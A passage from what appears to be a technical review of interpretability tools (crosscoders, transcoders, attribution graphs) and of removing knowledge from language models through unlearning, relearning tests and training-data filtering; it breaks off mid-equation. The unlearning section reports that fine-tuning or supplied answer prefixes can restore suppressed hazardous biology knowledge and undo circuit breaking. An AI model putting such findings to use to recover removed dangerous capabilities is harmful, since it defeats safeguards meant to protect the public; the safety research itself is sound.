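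The example proves that a transformer could work this way, but it doesn't show that training produces such networks. Finding an operation in a trained model that no single MLP performs would be convincing evidence. The theory is also incomplete. Mathematicians have derived limits on how many features a layer of a given width can hold, but Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features that several layers hold jointly.

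An engineer who wants to delete such a computation needs to know which weights perform it. Shi and colleagues review attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the originals, with only a few needed for any one input. In toy networks, it recovered mechanisms that the researchers knew spanned several layers. A later method needs less compute but confines each component to one weight matrix, so researchers have to group the components afterwards. In its toy tests, they already knew which components belonged together.

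### Thirteen features or three

Features that persist from layer to layer are a separate reason to describe layers together, even if each computation happens in a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with five hypothetical layers, L to L+4. Features 1 and 2 are already in the residual stream at layer L. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, and all three features then persist to layer L+4.

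Five separate SAEs, one per layer, would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 entries. The causal diagram would have ten arrows that only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next, plus two for each of the two layers that compute feature 3. An ideal dictionary that spans the layers would contain three features, with arrows from the first two to the third.

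Such a dictionary also lets researchers trace causes more directly. If a feature at layer 10 depends on one that the model computed at layer 1, they can link the two without following the chain of copies in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from what the model does.

The shorter description also omits a detail needed for editing the model. The three-feature diagram shows that feature 3 arises from features 1 and 2, but not that layers L+2 and L+3 both compute it in this example. If an engineer stopped only layer L+2 from contributing, feature 3 would still be in the stream.

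### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a dictionary of this kind. Write h(l) for the activations at layer l. Each layer has its own encoder matrix E(l), and the crosscoder adds up what they produce before deciding which features are active:

f = ReLU(E(1)h(1) + E(2)h(2) + … + E(n)h(n) + b).

The result is a single list of feature activations for all n layers. Each layer then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's activations from the shared list:

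ĥ(l) = D(l)f + c(l).

Column i of D(l), written dᵢ(l), is the direction of feature i at layer l. Its length shows how strongly the feature is represented in that layer. Because each feature has a separate column for every layer, it can point in different directions in different layers and still count as one feature, as long as it is active on the same text. With only one layer, the crosscoder is an ordinary SAE.

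Training minimises the reconstruction error, added up over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

Σₗ ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(n)‖).

The penalty weights each active feature by the sum of its lengths at all the layers. One could instead join the columns end to end and use the length of the resulting vector, √(‖dᵢ(1)‖² + … + ‖dᵢ(n)‖²). The choice affects how spread out the features look. A feature of length 1 at each of 18 layers has a weight of 18 under the sum, the same as 18 separate SAE features, but only about 4.2 under the joint length. If a feature has length 1 at a single layer, adding a length of 0.1 at a second layer raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005, so the joint length barely penalizes this spreading.

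Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. It makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and allows features that belong to one layer, whereas the joint length tends to produce only shared features. However, the joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features. Some later crosscoders have no such penalty. The one in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text, so a feature is not penalized for appearing at more layers.

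### Which layers a feature may read

The basic crosscoder is called acausal, because a feature can read later layers in order to reconstruct earlier ones. Two variants restrict this.

| Variant | Each feature reads | Each feature reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the model computes after that point |

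The restriction matters when choosing which layer to edit. Suppose an acausal crosscoder has a Madrid feature that is strong at layers 5 to 18. Its encoder might detect Madrid mainly at layer 18, where the answer is clearest, and its decoder would then fill in the value at layer 5. The feature correctly describes both layers, but its activation doesn't show that anything at layer 5 caused the state at layer 18. A weakly causal feature that reads only layer 5 at least shows that the information was present by that layer.

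Strictly causal features have to predict outputs from earlier inputs. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs from the residual stream below them. Lindsey and colleagues note that these features, as they define them, can't capture what attention computes. The definitions vary somewhat between papers. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a causal crosscoder may read several layers if none is later than the current one.

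The weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one to perform equally well. It used training compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal version but slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues thought that faster code for sparse decoders might make it more efficient than the SAEs.

### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on the residual streams of all 18 layers of a model to find out whether layers share structure in practice. They compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer, over a range of dictionary sizes and training lengths.

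With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. But each of its features needs an encoder and a decoder vector at every layer, so a crosscoder with F features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with F features each. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it could describe the whole model to a given accuracy with far fewer active features. Researchers could in principle get a similar result by clustering SAE features that are active on the same text, but SAEs vary between training runs, which makes the features hard to match.

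This is good evidence that neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, but much weaker evidence that they compute it together. The residual stream carries features forward, so 18 SAEs would contain many duplicates even if each feature came from a single layer.

In a random sample of 50 features, most were strongest at one layer and faded in the layers before and after it, sometimes abruptly but often gradually. Many had a substantial length at most or even all of the layers. The researchers also trained crosscoders whose features covered only a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to get most of the benefit with less computation. The loss improved almost in proportion to the width of the window, from one layer to 18, so there was no typical width that would have fitted most features.

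Lindsey and colleagues caution that a gradual rise in the length of a feature's decoder vectors across layers doesn't prove cross-layer superposition, because one layer could produce the feature and the next amplify it. A crosscoder would learn the same lengths in both cases. Telling them apart requires circuit analysis, such as blocking the first layer and measuring what the second still writes. The researchers did not do this analysis.

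The gradual fall after the peak may simply result from how the researchers rescaled each layer's activations to make all layers count about equally in training. Activations usually grow with depth, so a feature that the stream carries forward unchanged makes up a shrinking share of them. After rescaling, it would seem to fade even though no layer had removed any of it. Nicolaou (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that only one or two layers typically drive a crosscoder feature's activation, so the learned lengths can also overstate how many layers a feature depends on.

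Rescaling can't explain the changes in direction. Feature directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where a feature stayed strong. Some features persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. This suggests that later layers do more than pass features along in the residual stream.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that state and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Features in the third group had only weakly similar directions in the two places. This suggests a mechanism in which the MLP relays many features without computing anything new from them, but represents them along a different direction.

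The drift is perhaps the most practical finding for editing a model at one layer. If an engineer finds a fact's direction at layer 10 and removes that direction from every later state, the edit would miss any part of the feature that had moved to another direction by layer 15. Removing the feature only at layer 10, before later MLPs relay it, should also weaken the later copies, but only if they came from layer 10 and not from a separate computation.

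Features also affect one another at each MLP. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measured this in a model with 33 million parameters by finding, for each neuron and each token, the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. On average, this feature supplied only 30% of the total contribution. When the researchers kept only each neuron's dominant feature in the second layer, the model retained about 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. So most neurons respond to a mixture of features, and removing one feature can change how the next MLP handles the others. Penalizing these interactions during the crosscoder's training raised the share of performance retained from about 10% to 63%.

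### One dictionary for all layers

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation for the whole stack of layers, so it can't show a feature being active at layer 5 and inactive at layer 12 on the same token. Lawson and colleagues started with a crosscoder-like design, which joined the states of all layers into one long vector, but abandoned it partly for this reason. Their multi-layer SAE instead treats the state at each layer as a separate training example, so a feature can be active at some layers and inactive at others.

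Lawson and colleagues measured how much a feature's active layer varies between tokens by calculating the variance of the layers at which the feature was active, weighted by the strength of its activation. A feature active at only one layer has a variance of zero. Across eight models, the variance for a single feature over all tokens was between 54 and 88% of the variance for all features together. The variance for a single feature on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of that feature's variance over all tokens.

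In a 24-layer model that used all its layers equally, the standard deviation over layers would be 6.9 layers. With ratios of 70% and 5%, a typical feature would have a standard deviation of 5.8 layers over all tokens, but only 1.3 layers on any one token. A feature can therefore appear in almost any layer of the model, even if it is confined to one or two layers on a given token.

This seems to contradict the crosscoder results, where many features extended over most of the model. Much of the disagreement may arise because a feature's direction can drift from layer to layer, which a crosscoder can follow but the multi-layer SAE can't. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this drift by applying one transformation to each whole layer. The correction spread activity on a single token over somewhat more layers, but it couldn't follow features that drift in different ways.

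This SAE keeps only the 32 largest activations for each state, which could also make features seem to last for fewer layers than they do. A feature that persists at constant strength could drop out of the top 32 as other features grow stronger, even though its direction remains in the stream for later layers to read. The SAE also fitted the two largest models less well, leaving 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with around 10% in most of the others.

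If the pattern is real, editing the model's states at a fixed layer would be unreliable. Subtracting a feature at layer 10 would affect the tokens on which it is active there but miss those on which it appears only at layer 16. The pattern fits with TULIP's formation–readout boundary, which also moved from one input to another. It has less bearing on edits to weights, because the same weights in an early layer could produce a feature that becomes visible at different depths, depending on how many layers the model needs to resolve the context.

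### What an earlier layer already predicts

A third approach measures how much of a later state is new. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, selected a few layers of a model and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each one to the next:

h(12) ≈ A h(6) + c.

They then trained the SAE for layer 12 on the difference between the true state and this prediction, and added the SAE's output back to the prediction to reconstruct the full state. The resulting residualized SAE should use its features to represent what layers 7 to 12 have added, rather than to copy what was already present at layer 6.

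The linear maps explained a large part of the later states in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers tried several layer spacings in Gemma, and the maps explained less as the selected layers got further apart. With the predictable part removed, the SAEs had fewer near-duplicate directions. They captured less of the variance in the raw activations (78 to 86% in Pythia, against 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs) but preserved the model's behaviour better in most tests. When the researchers replaced the states at several layers of Gemma one after another during a single run, residualized SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary ones. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when only a few features could be active.

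Poduval and colleagues also tested whether the damage from several replacements adds up. Suppose replacing layer 6 alone raises the loss by 0.5, replacing layer 12 alone also raises it by 0.5, and replacing both raises it by 0.7. The combined effect is 0.3 smaller than the sum. With ordinary SAEs, the combined effect fell far short of the sum, but it came much closer with residualized ones, except when very few features could be active. Likewise, in knowledge removal, if two layers carry much of the same information, the measured effects of editing each one separately don't predict the effect of editing both.

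Poduval and colleagues fitted the linear map to ordinary, unedited runs, so it captures correlation and not necessarily cause. If an engineer changes the state at layer 6 by δ, the map predicts a change of Aδ at layer 12, but the actual change may differ. Suppose layers 5 and 11 both look up Madrid whenever a prompt asks for the capital of Spain. Madrid is then present at layer 6 whenever it is present at layer 12, so the map can predict it at layer 12 from the state at layer 6, and the residualized SAE at layer 12 needs no Madrid feature. An engineer who concluded that layer 12 had inherited the fact from layer 6 would edit layer 5, and layer 11 would supply it again.

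Poduval and colleagues' removal tests gave mixed results. In one test, they deleted features associated with a target concept and checked whether this affected a classifier for that concept more than other classifiers. Residualized SAEs mostly did better. In a stricter test, they tried to remove a misleading attribute from the data while keeping the information that a classifier needed for its task, and ordinary SAEs usually did better. With 160 active features per state and deletions at all four selected layers of Pythia, ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 and residualized ones −0.124, where higher is better and a negative score means that the intervention made things worse. They suggest that deleting residualized features at several layers together can also remove information the task depends on. A dictionary with fewer duplicates is therefore not necessarily a better guide to what can safely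 be removed.

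## Replacing the model's MLP layers: per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

SAEs and crosscoders describe the states that pass through a model, but they don't show how an MLP turns one state into the next. Suppose one SAE finds "Spain" and "capital" in the state before an MLP, and another finds "Madrid" in the MLP's output. Thousands of neurons lie in between, and most respond to mixtures of features. One neuron might compute ReLU(S + C − 1), where S and C are the strengths of "Spain" and "capital". If both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either feature brings it to zero, so each seems responsible for the whole output. If S is 2 instead, the neuron outputs 2 and removing "capital" only halves it, so no fixed number describes how strongly "capital" contributes to "Madrid".

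A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP. Its encoder reads the MLP's input x, and its decoder predicts the MLP's output y:

z = f(Ux + b), ŷ = Dz + c.

A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, but training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where y is the MLP's output rather than the state the encoder reads. A single feature could detect "Spain" together with "capital" and write "Madrid", so the nonlinear step happens inside the feature. Only attention, normalisation and the residual stream lie between one feature's output and a later feature's input, and this path becomes linear if researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from one run. Contributions to a later feature then add up, which is why McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, recommend transcoders for tracing circuits. They also trained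 a version with an extra linear term, Wx, so that features don't have to represent what the MLP merely passes along or rotates.

### One feature with many outputs

With a per-layer transcoder (PLT) for each MLP, a feature that ten layers amplify in turn appears ten times. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, can merge these copies. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream that the MLP of layer ℓ reads and y(ℓ) for that MLP's output. The features at layer ℓ have activations

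a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each feature reads at one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. The prediction for one MLP therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Training minimises

Σₗ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ aᵢ(ℓ)),

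where dᵢ(ℓ) joins all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer ℓ end to end, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

As with crosscoders, the penalty depends on joint length, so it grows slowly as a feature writes to more layers, and tanh slows that growth further. Suppose c times the activation is 2. A feature that writes with length 1 to a single layer has a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.96. If it writes with length 1 to each of 16 layers, its joint length is 4 and its penalty is tanh(8), which is almost exactly 1. Sixteen separate single-layer features would have a total penalty of about 15.4. Training will therefore produce one early feature rather than sixteen later ones whenever the early one predicts the outputs nearly as well, even if the model used sixteen MLPs to compute them.

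The Anthropic researchers trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's largest CLT had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to a graph

A replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of the MLP outputs and runs attention as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, and replacements built with PLTs did worse. The researchers chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text. Errors also compound because the CLT learned from the original's states but here reads states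 that its own earlier predictions have altered.

A model whose answers differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors, and the CLT's error at every layer and token. They then freeze the patterns and factors and add the errors back as constants. The local model is built to reproduce the original's states and output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

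They next draw an attribution graph of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ Σₗ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ.

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ(ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, J(ℓ) is the frozen linear map from layer ℓ to the layer of t, and eₜ is the direction that t reads. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. If s has an activation of 2, and its outputs at layers 5, 6 and 7 contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 along eₜ, the edge weight is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.0. The graph shows only this total, although the decoders still hold the separate figures for each layer.

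Such a graph can have millions of edges, so the last step is to prune it. The researchers first keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of them. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% and 95%.

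Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what attention moved from one token to another but not why it attended there, and this matters for factual recall. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. If attention in later layers picks out the attribute that fits the question, as in the three-step account of recall, these graphs omit part of that step.

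### Shorter paths, higher scores

The researchers compared the two kinds of transcoder on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each. The table describes single graphs that they published as examples. The path lengths come from an analogy about capital cities, and the two scores come from a sentence that ends in "telephone".

| Measure | What it measures | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
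| Average path length | Steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, with influential paths counting for more | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | Share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, with influential nodes counting for more | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | Share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens and not to an error | 0.61 | 0.37 |

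Across a larger set of prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the two scores more, on average, than any other change in method.

Completeness gives partial credit for each step, but the replacement score counts only paths with no errors at any step, so it depends heavily on the number of steps. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a path of two steps keeps 0.8², or 64%, of its influence, and a path of four steps keeps 0.8⁴, or 41%. A CLT can therefore get a much better replacement score by having fewer steps, even if it explains each step no better. This is a real advantage only if the original model also takes fewer steps.

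A CLT also takes more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features, because each feature has, on average, roughly half as many decoders as the model has layers. *Circuit Tracing* reports that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

### The Copenhagen chain

The correct completion of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is "Denmark". In the PLT graph, one path runs through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces them with features at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

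This repetition may be needed to keep "Copenhagen" strong enough for later layers to read. The residual stream grows with depth, so a feature that no layer amplifies makes up less and less of it. In many models, including the 18-layer one, the growth is exponential. At 10% growth per layer, such a feature would lose about half of its relative strength in seven layers.

Merging the chain makes the graph much easier to read and tracing more reliable. If one of the seven PLTs lacks a Copenhagen feature, the path breaks there, and a researcher can't follow it back to the prompt. Such a break is less likely with the CLT, which needs only the early feature.

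But in the PLT graph, unlike the CLT graph, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other through the following layers. The Anthropic researchers say that if the original model does this too, the CLT is unfaithful to it. The difference could matter to an engineer who erases "Copenhagen" from the stream at layer 10. According to the PLT graph, the Denmark features could bring it back a few layers later, but the CLT graph shows no such route.

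### How far a change can be followed

As one test of the local replacement model's faithfulness, the researchers made the same change to its state and the original model's state at a single token, for example by changing an early feature. They then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. They kept attention frozen in both models.

One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With that similarity, a prediction of the right size would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4, so the error in direction could account for all of the measured error at this distance. Over more layers, the direction gradually got worse and the size could become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause, because the real model would rescale a state that had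 grown and the local model doesn't.

PLTs were about as faithful as the CLT in direction. Their squared error was lower than the CLT's after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers. A better replacement score therefore did not mean a clearly more faithful response to interventions.

The results look better for links between pairs of features. When the researchers ablated each feature in turn on 20 prompts, the influence that the graph assigned to a pair had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They point out that this test is partly circular. With attention frozen, a direct link between two features is almost certain to show up in the experiment, so only the indirect effects test the graph. Removal depends on these indirect effects. The graphs are least reliable on questions such as whether disabling an early feature will eliminate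 an answer many layers later.

### Newer comparisons

Later work on other models has found a smaller advantage for CLTs, or none. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) retrained both kinds of transcoder on the same text for eight language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They replaced the state at one layer at a time and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved (the KL divergence; lower is better). CLTs did better on all eight models, by 10 to 14%, scoring 0.062 against 0.070 on Gemma-2-2B. However, the CLTs had more parameters, and replacing one state at a time doesn't allow errors to build up.

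Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, did let errors build up. They worked with CLIP, a model that labels images by matching them to text. Its 12-layer image transformer has one token for each patch of the image and one that summarises the whole. When they replaced all 12 MLPs at every token, classification accuracy fell with both kinds, and slightly further with CLTs:

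| Image set | Original | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

When per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) replaced the MLPs only at the summary token, both stayed within half a percentage point of the original model. The CLT's predictions for the patch tokens drew mostly on features from the same layer, while its predictions for the summary token drew on many layers. If most of the computation at the patch tokens happens within single layers, cross-layer decoders can add little there. The result may not apply to language models, which don't divide their tokens into patch and summary tokens.

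Open releases now let other researchers make such comparisons, though mostly on small models. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs and PLTs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. It has CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter versions, probably because the number of parameters in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues also found that CLTs gave sparser graphs than PLTs, and illustrate this with one prompt on the 1-billion-parameter model. Their team had already deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

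*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are well above the scores of Anthropic's example graph, but scores depend on the model and the prompts, so the difference doesn't show that the newer CLTs are better. Training the Llama CLT took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

Among these releases, the largest model with an open CLT is Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published this CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK*. It activates 360 features per token and learns how to divide them among the layers. The CLT was least accurate in the middle layers. With ten features per layer, it left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Letting it move features to those layers reduced this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

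It took those extra features mainly from the last layers. On an average token, layer 36 had fewer than one active feature of its own, yet its error was at most 2.2 percentage points higher than in the version with ten. Features from earlier layers were evidently predicting most of what its MLP wrote. In the real model, that MLP still computes its output with its own weights. A CLT feature's position shows where the information needed to predict an output is first available, but the weights that produce the output may be in a later layer.

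PLT features can have a much closer connection to the weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features are nearly copies of single MLP neurons, reading and writing almost the same directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these near-copies made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary but more than half of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs.

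Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the neurons themselves, keeping only the most active ones and training a linear map to correct their combined output. It reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders but preserved the model's predictions better. In *Circuit Tracing*, neurons had done much worse than either kind of transcoder, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same poor result without the correction. Each neuron belongs to one layer, so an engineer who finds a feature that matches a single neuron knows which weights to change. But such features were rare in the early layers, and causal tracing places much of factual recall in the first third of the network.

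## The view that lasting removal depends on training, not on finding the place

Causal tracing, crosscoders and transcoders all take a finished model and look for where its knowledge is. Some researchers think that this is already too late. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. (A base model is what comes out of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.)

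The usual explanation is entanglement, meaning that what a model learns for one subject overlaps with what it needs for others. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient Routing* that much of what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. They also note that models relearn a concept very quickly after researchers prune it, perhaps because it is hard to identify the exact part of a trained network that performs a task. If they are right, a developer who wants to remove knowledge for good has to withhold the text that teaches it, control which weights learn from that text, or train a replacement model.

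### Retraining on some facts to look for others

Much of the evidence for this view comes from a relearning test that Deeb and Roger published in October 2024. They took a Llama 3 8B model that had undergone unlearning, retrained it on some of the forgotten facts, and checked whether other forgotten facts, unrelated to those, returned.

This design separates suppression from deletion because suppression is likely to affect many facts in the same way. For example, an unlearning method might train the model to answer badly whenever a question asks for a date. Retraining the model on some of the dates reverses that tendency, so it can give the other dates again too. If the method had deleted the dates, retraining on some of them would not restore the rest.

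They ran the test on several kinds of facts, including the years of twentieth-century events, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays that they first had to teach the model. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method should remove the fact and not just one way of phrasing it. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on other text. Their measure was

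recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining).

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so if the original model scored 80%, complete deletion would give a rate of about 31% (25/80). Retraining still recovered much of what the researchers had tried to remove when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, so the need to protect other abilities doesn't explain the high rates.

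For the invented birthdays, by contrast, recovery was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so good results on TOFU, whether for TULIP or another method, may overstate how well the method removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

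In another experiment, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate, and then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the weights trained to store them hadn't changed. Retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. An unlearning method can evidently reduce accuracy to near chance without changing the layers that hold the facts.

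A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it was only hidden. If a method hid each fact separately, for instance in different layers, retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The test also requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, so it can't be used for skills such as programming.

Newer studies also suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) asked unlearned models for the names of invented authors and supplied the answer's opening words, up to the name. The models then gave the correct name about 90% of the time, so unlearning had mostly blocked the wording that leads to the name. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) ran a small controlled test in which a secret returned within one to three training steps, whichever component the researchers had edited.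 That training used the secret itself, so the result is weaker evidence than the recovery of facts left out of the training would be.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a small change can suppress a feature. In a small network whose outputs pass through a ReLU, training can push a feature's score below zero, where the ReLU always outputs zero. The score may still distinguish inputs that have the feature from those that don't, and restoring a single saved constant partly exposes the feature again. The study doesn't establish that language models behave this way.

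### Filtering the training data

A model can't retain what it never learned, so the most direct approach is to leave the unwanted documents out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two stages. A text search flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist, and it flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, can then classify the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. This classifier used less than 1% of the compute for training the model. In one version the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged. In another they used it only for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained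 more technical text, and it cut the share of documents removed from that portion from 9.4% to 5.0%.

A model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP, well above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

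The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from the removed field, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful topics at several layers. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

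O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. Building WMDP and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000, even though their content is relatively harmless.

Filtering does not help when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. How much this matters depends on the case, because someone who already has the passage can read it without a model.

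Filtering training data may also work only for facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere in its training data.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, because an otherwise harmless document may contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. In one version, the model reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaces them in the text. To label the tokens, they picked about 600 medical features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, marked tokens that activated them strongly, and trained a small classifier on those labels. SAE features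 can therefore help with removal without anyone editing the model they came from.

The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When medical tokens in its training data were replaced, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

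The relearning results were less dramatic. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match one trained on unfiltered data. The model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many as a model unlearned with RMU, but the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for filtering documents. Stray medical passages in the remaining documents could partly explain the difference, though the studies also differ in subject, model size and end point.

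The main drawback of filtering is that it requires a new pretraining run, so it can't remove knowledge from existing models. A developer who later wants to remove something else has to pretrain again.

### Creating a place for the knowledge

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, so more than half of the text it flagged was harmless. A looser filter would discard less harmless text but miss more hazardous text, which the model would then learn from.

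Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the unwanted text in training but controls which weights learn from it. In ordinary training, the computer works out how to change each weight by passing derivatives of the loss L backwards through the network. Gradient routing multiplies these derivatives by a mask that depends on the text. For a text z and a component v that feeds into later components u, the modified derivative is

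D(v) = Σᵤ α(v→u, z) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v,

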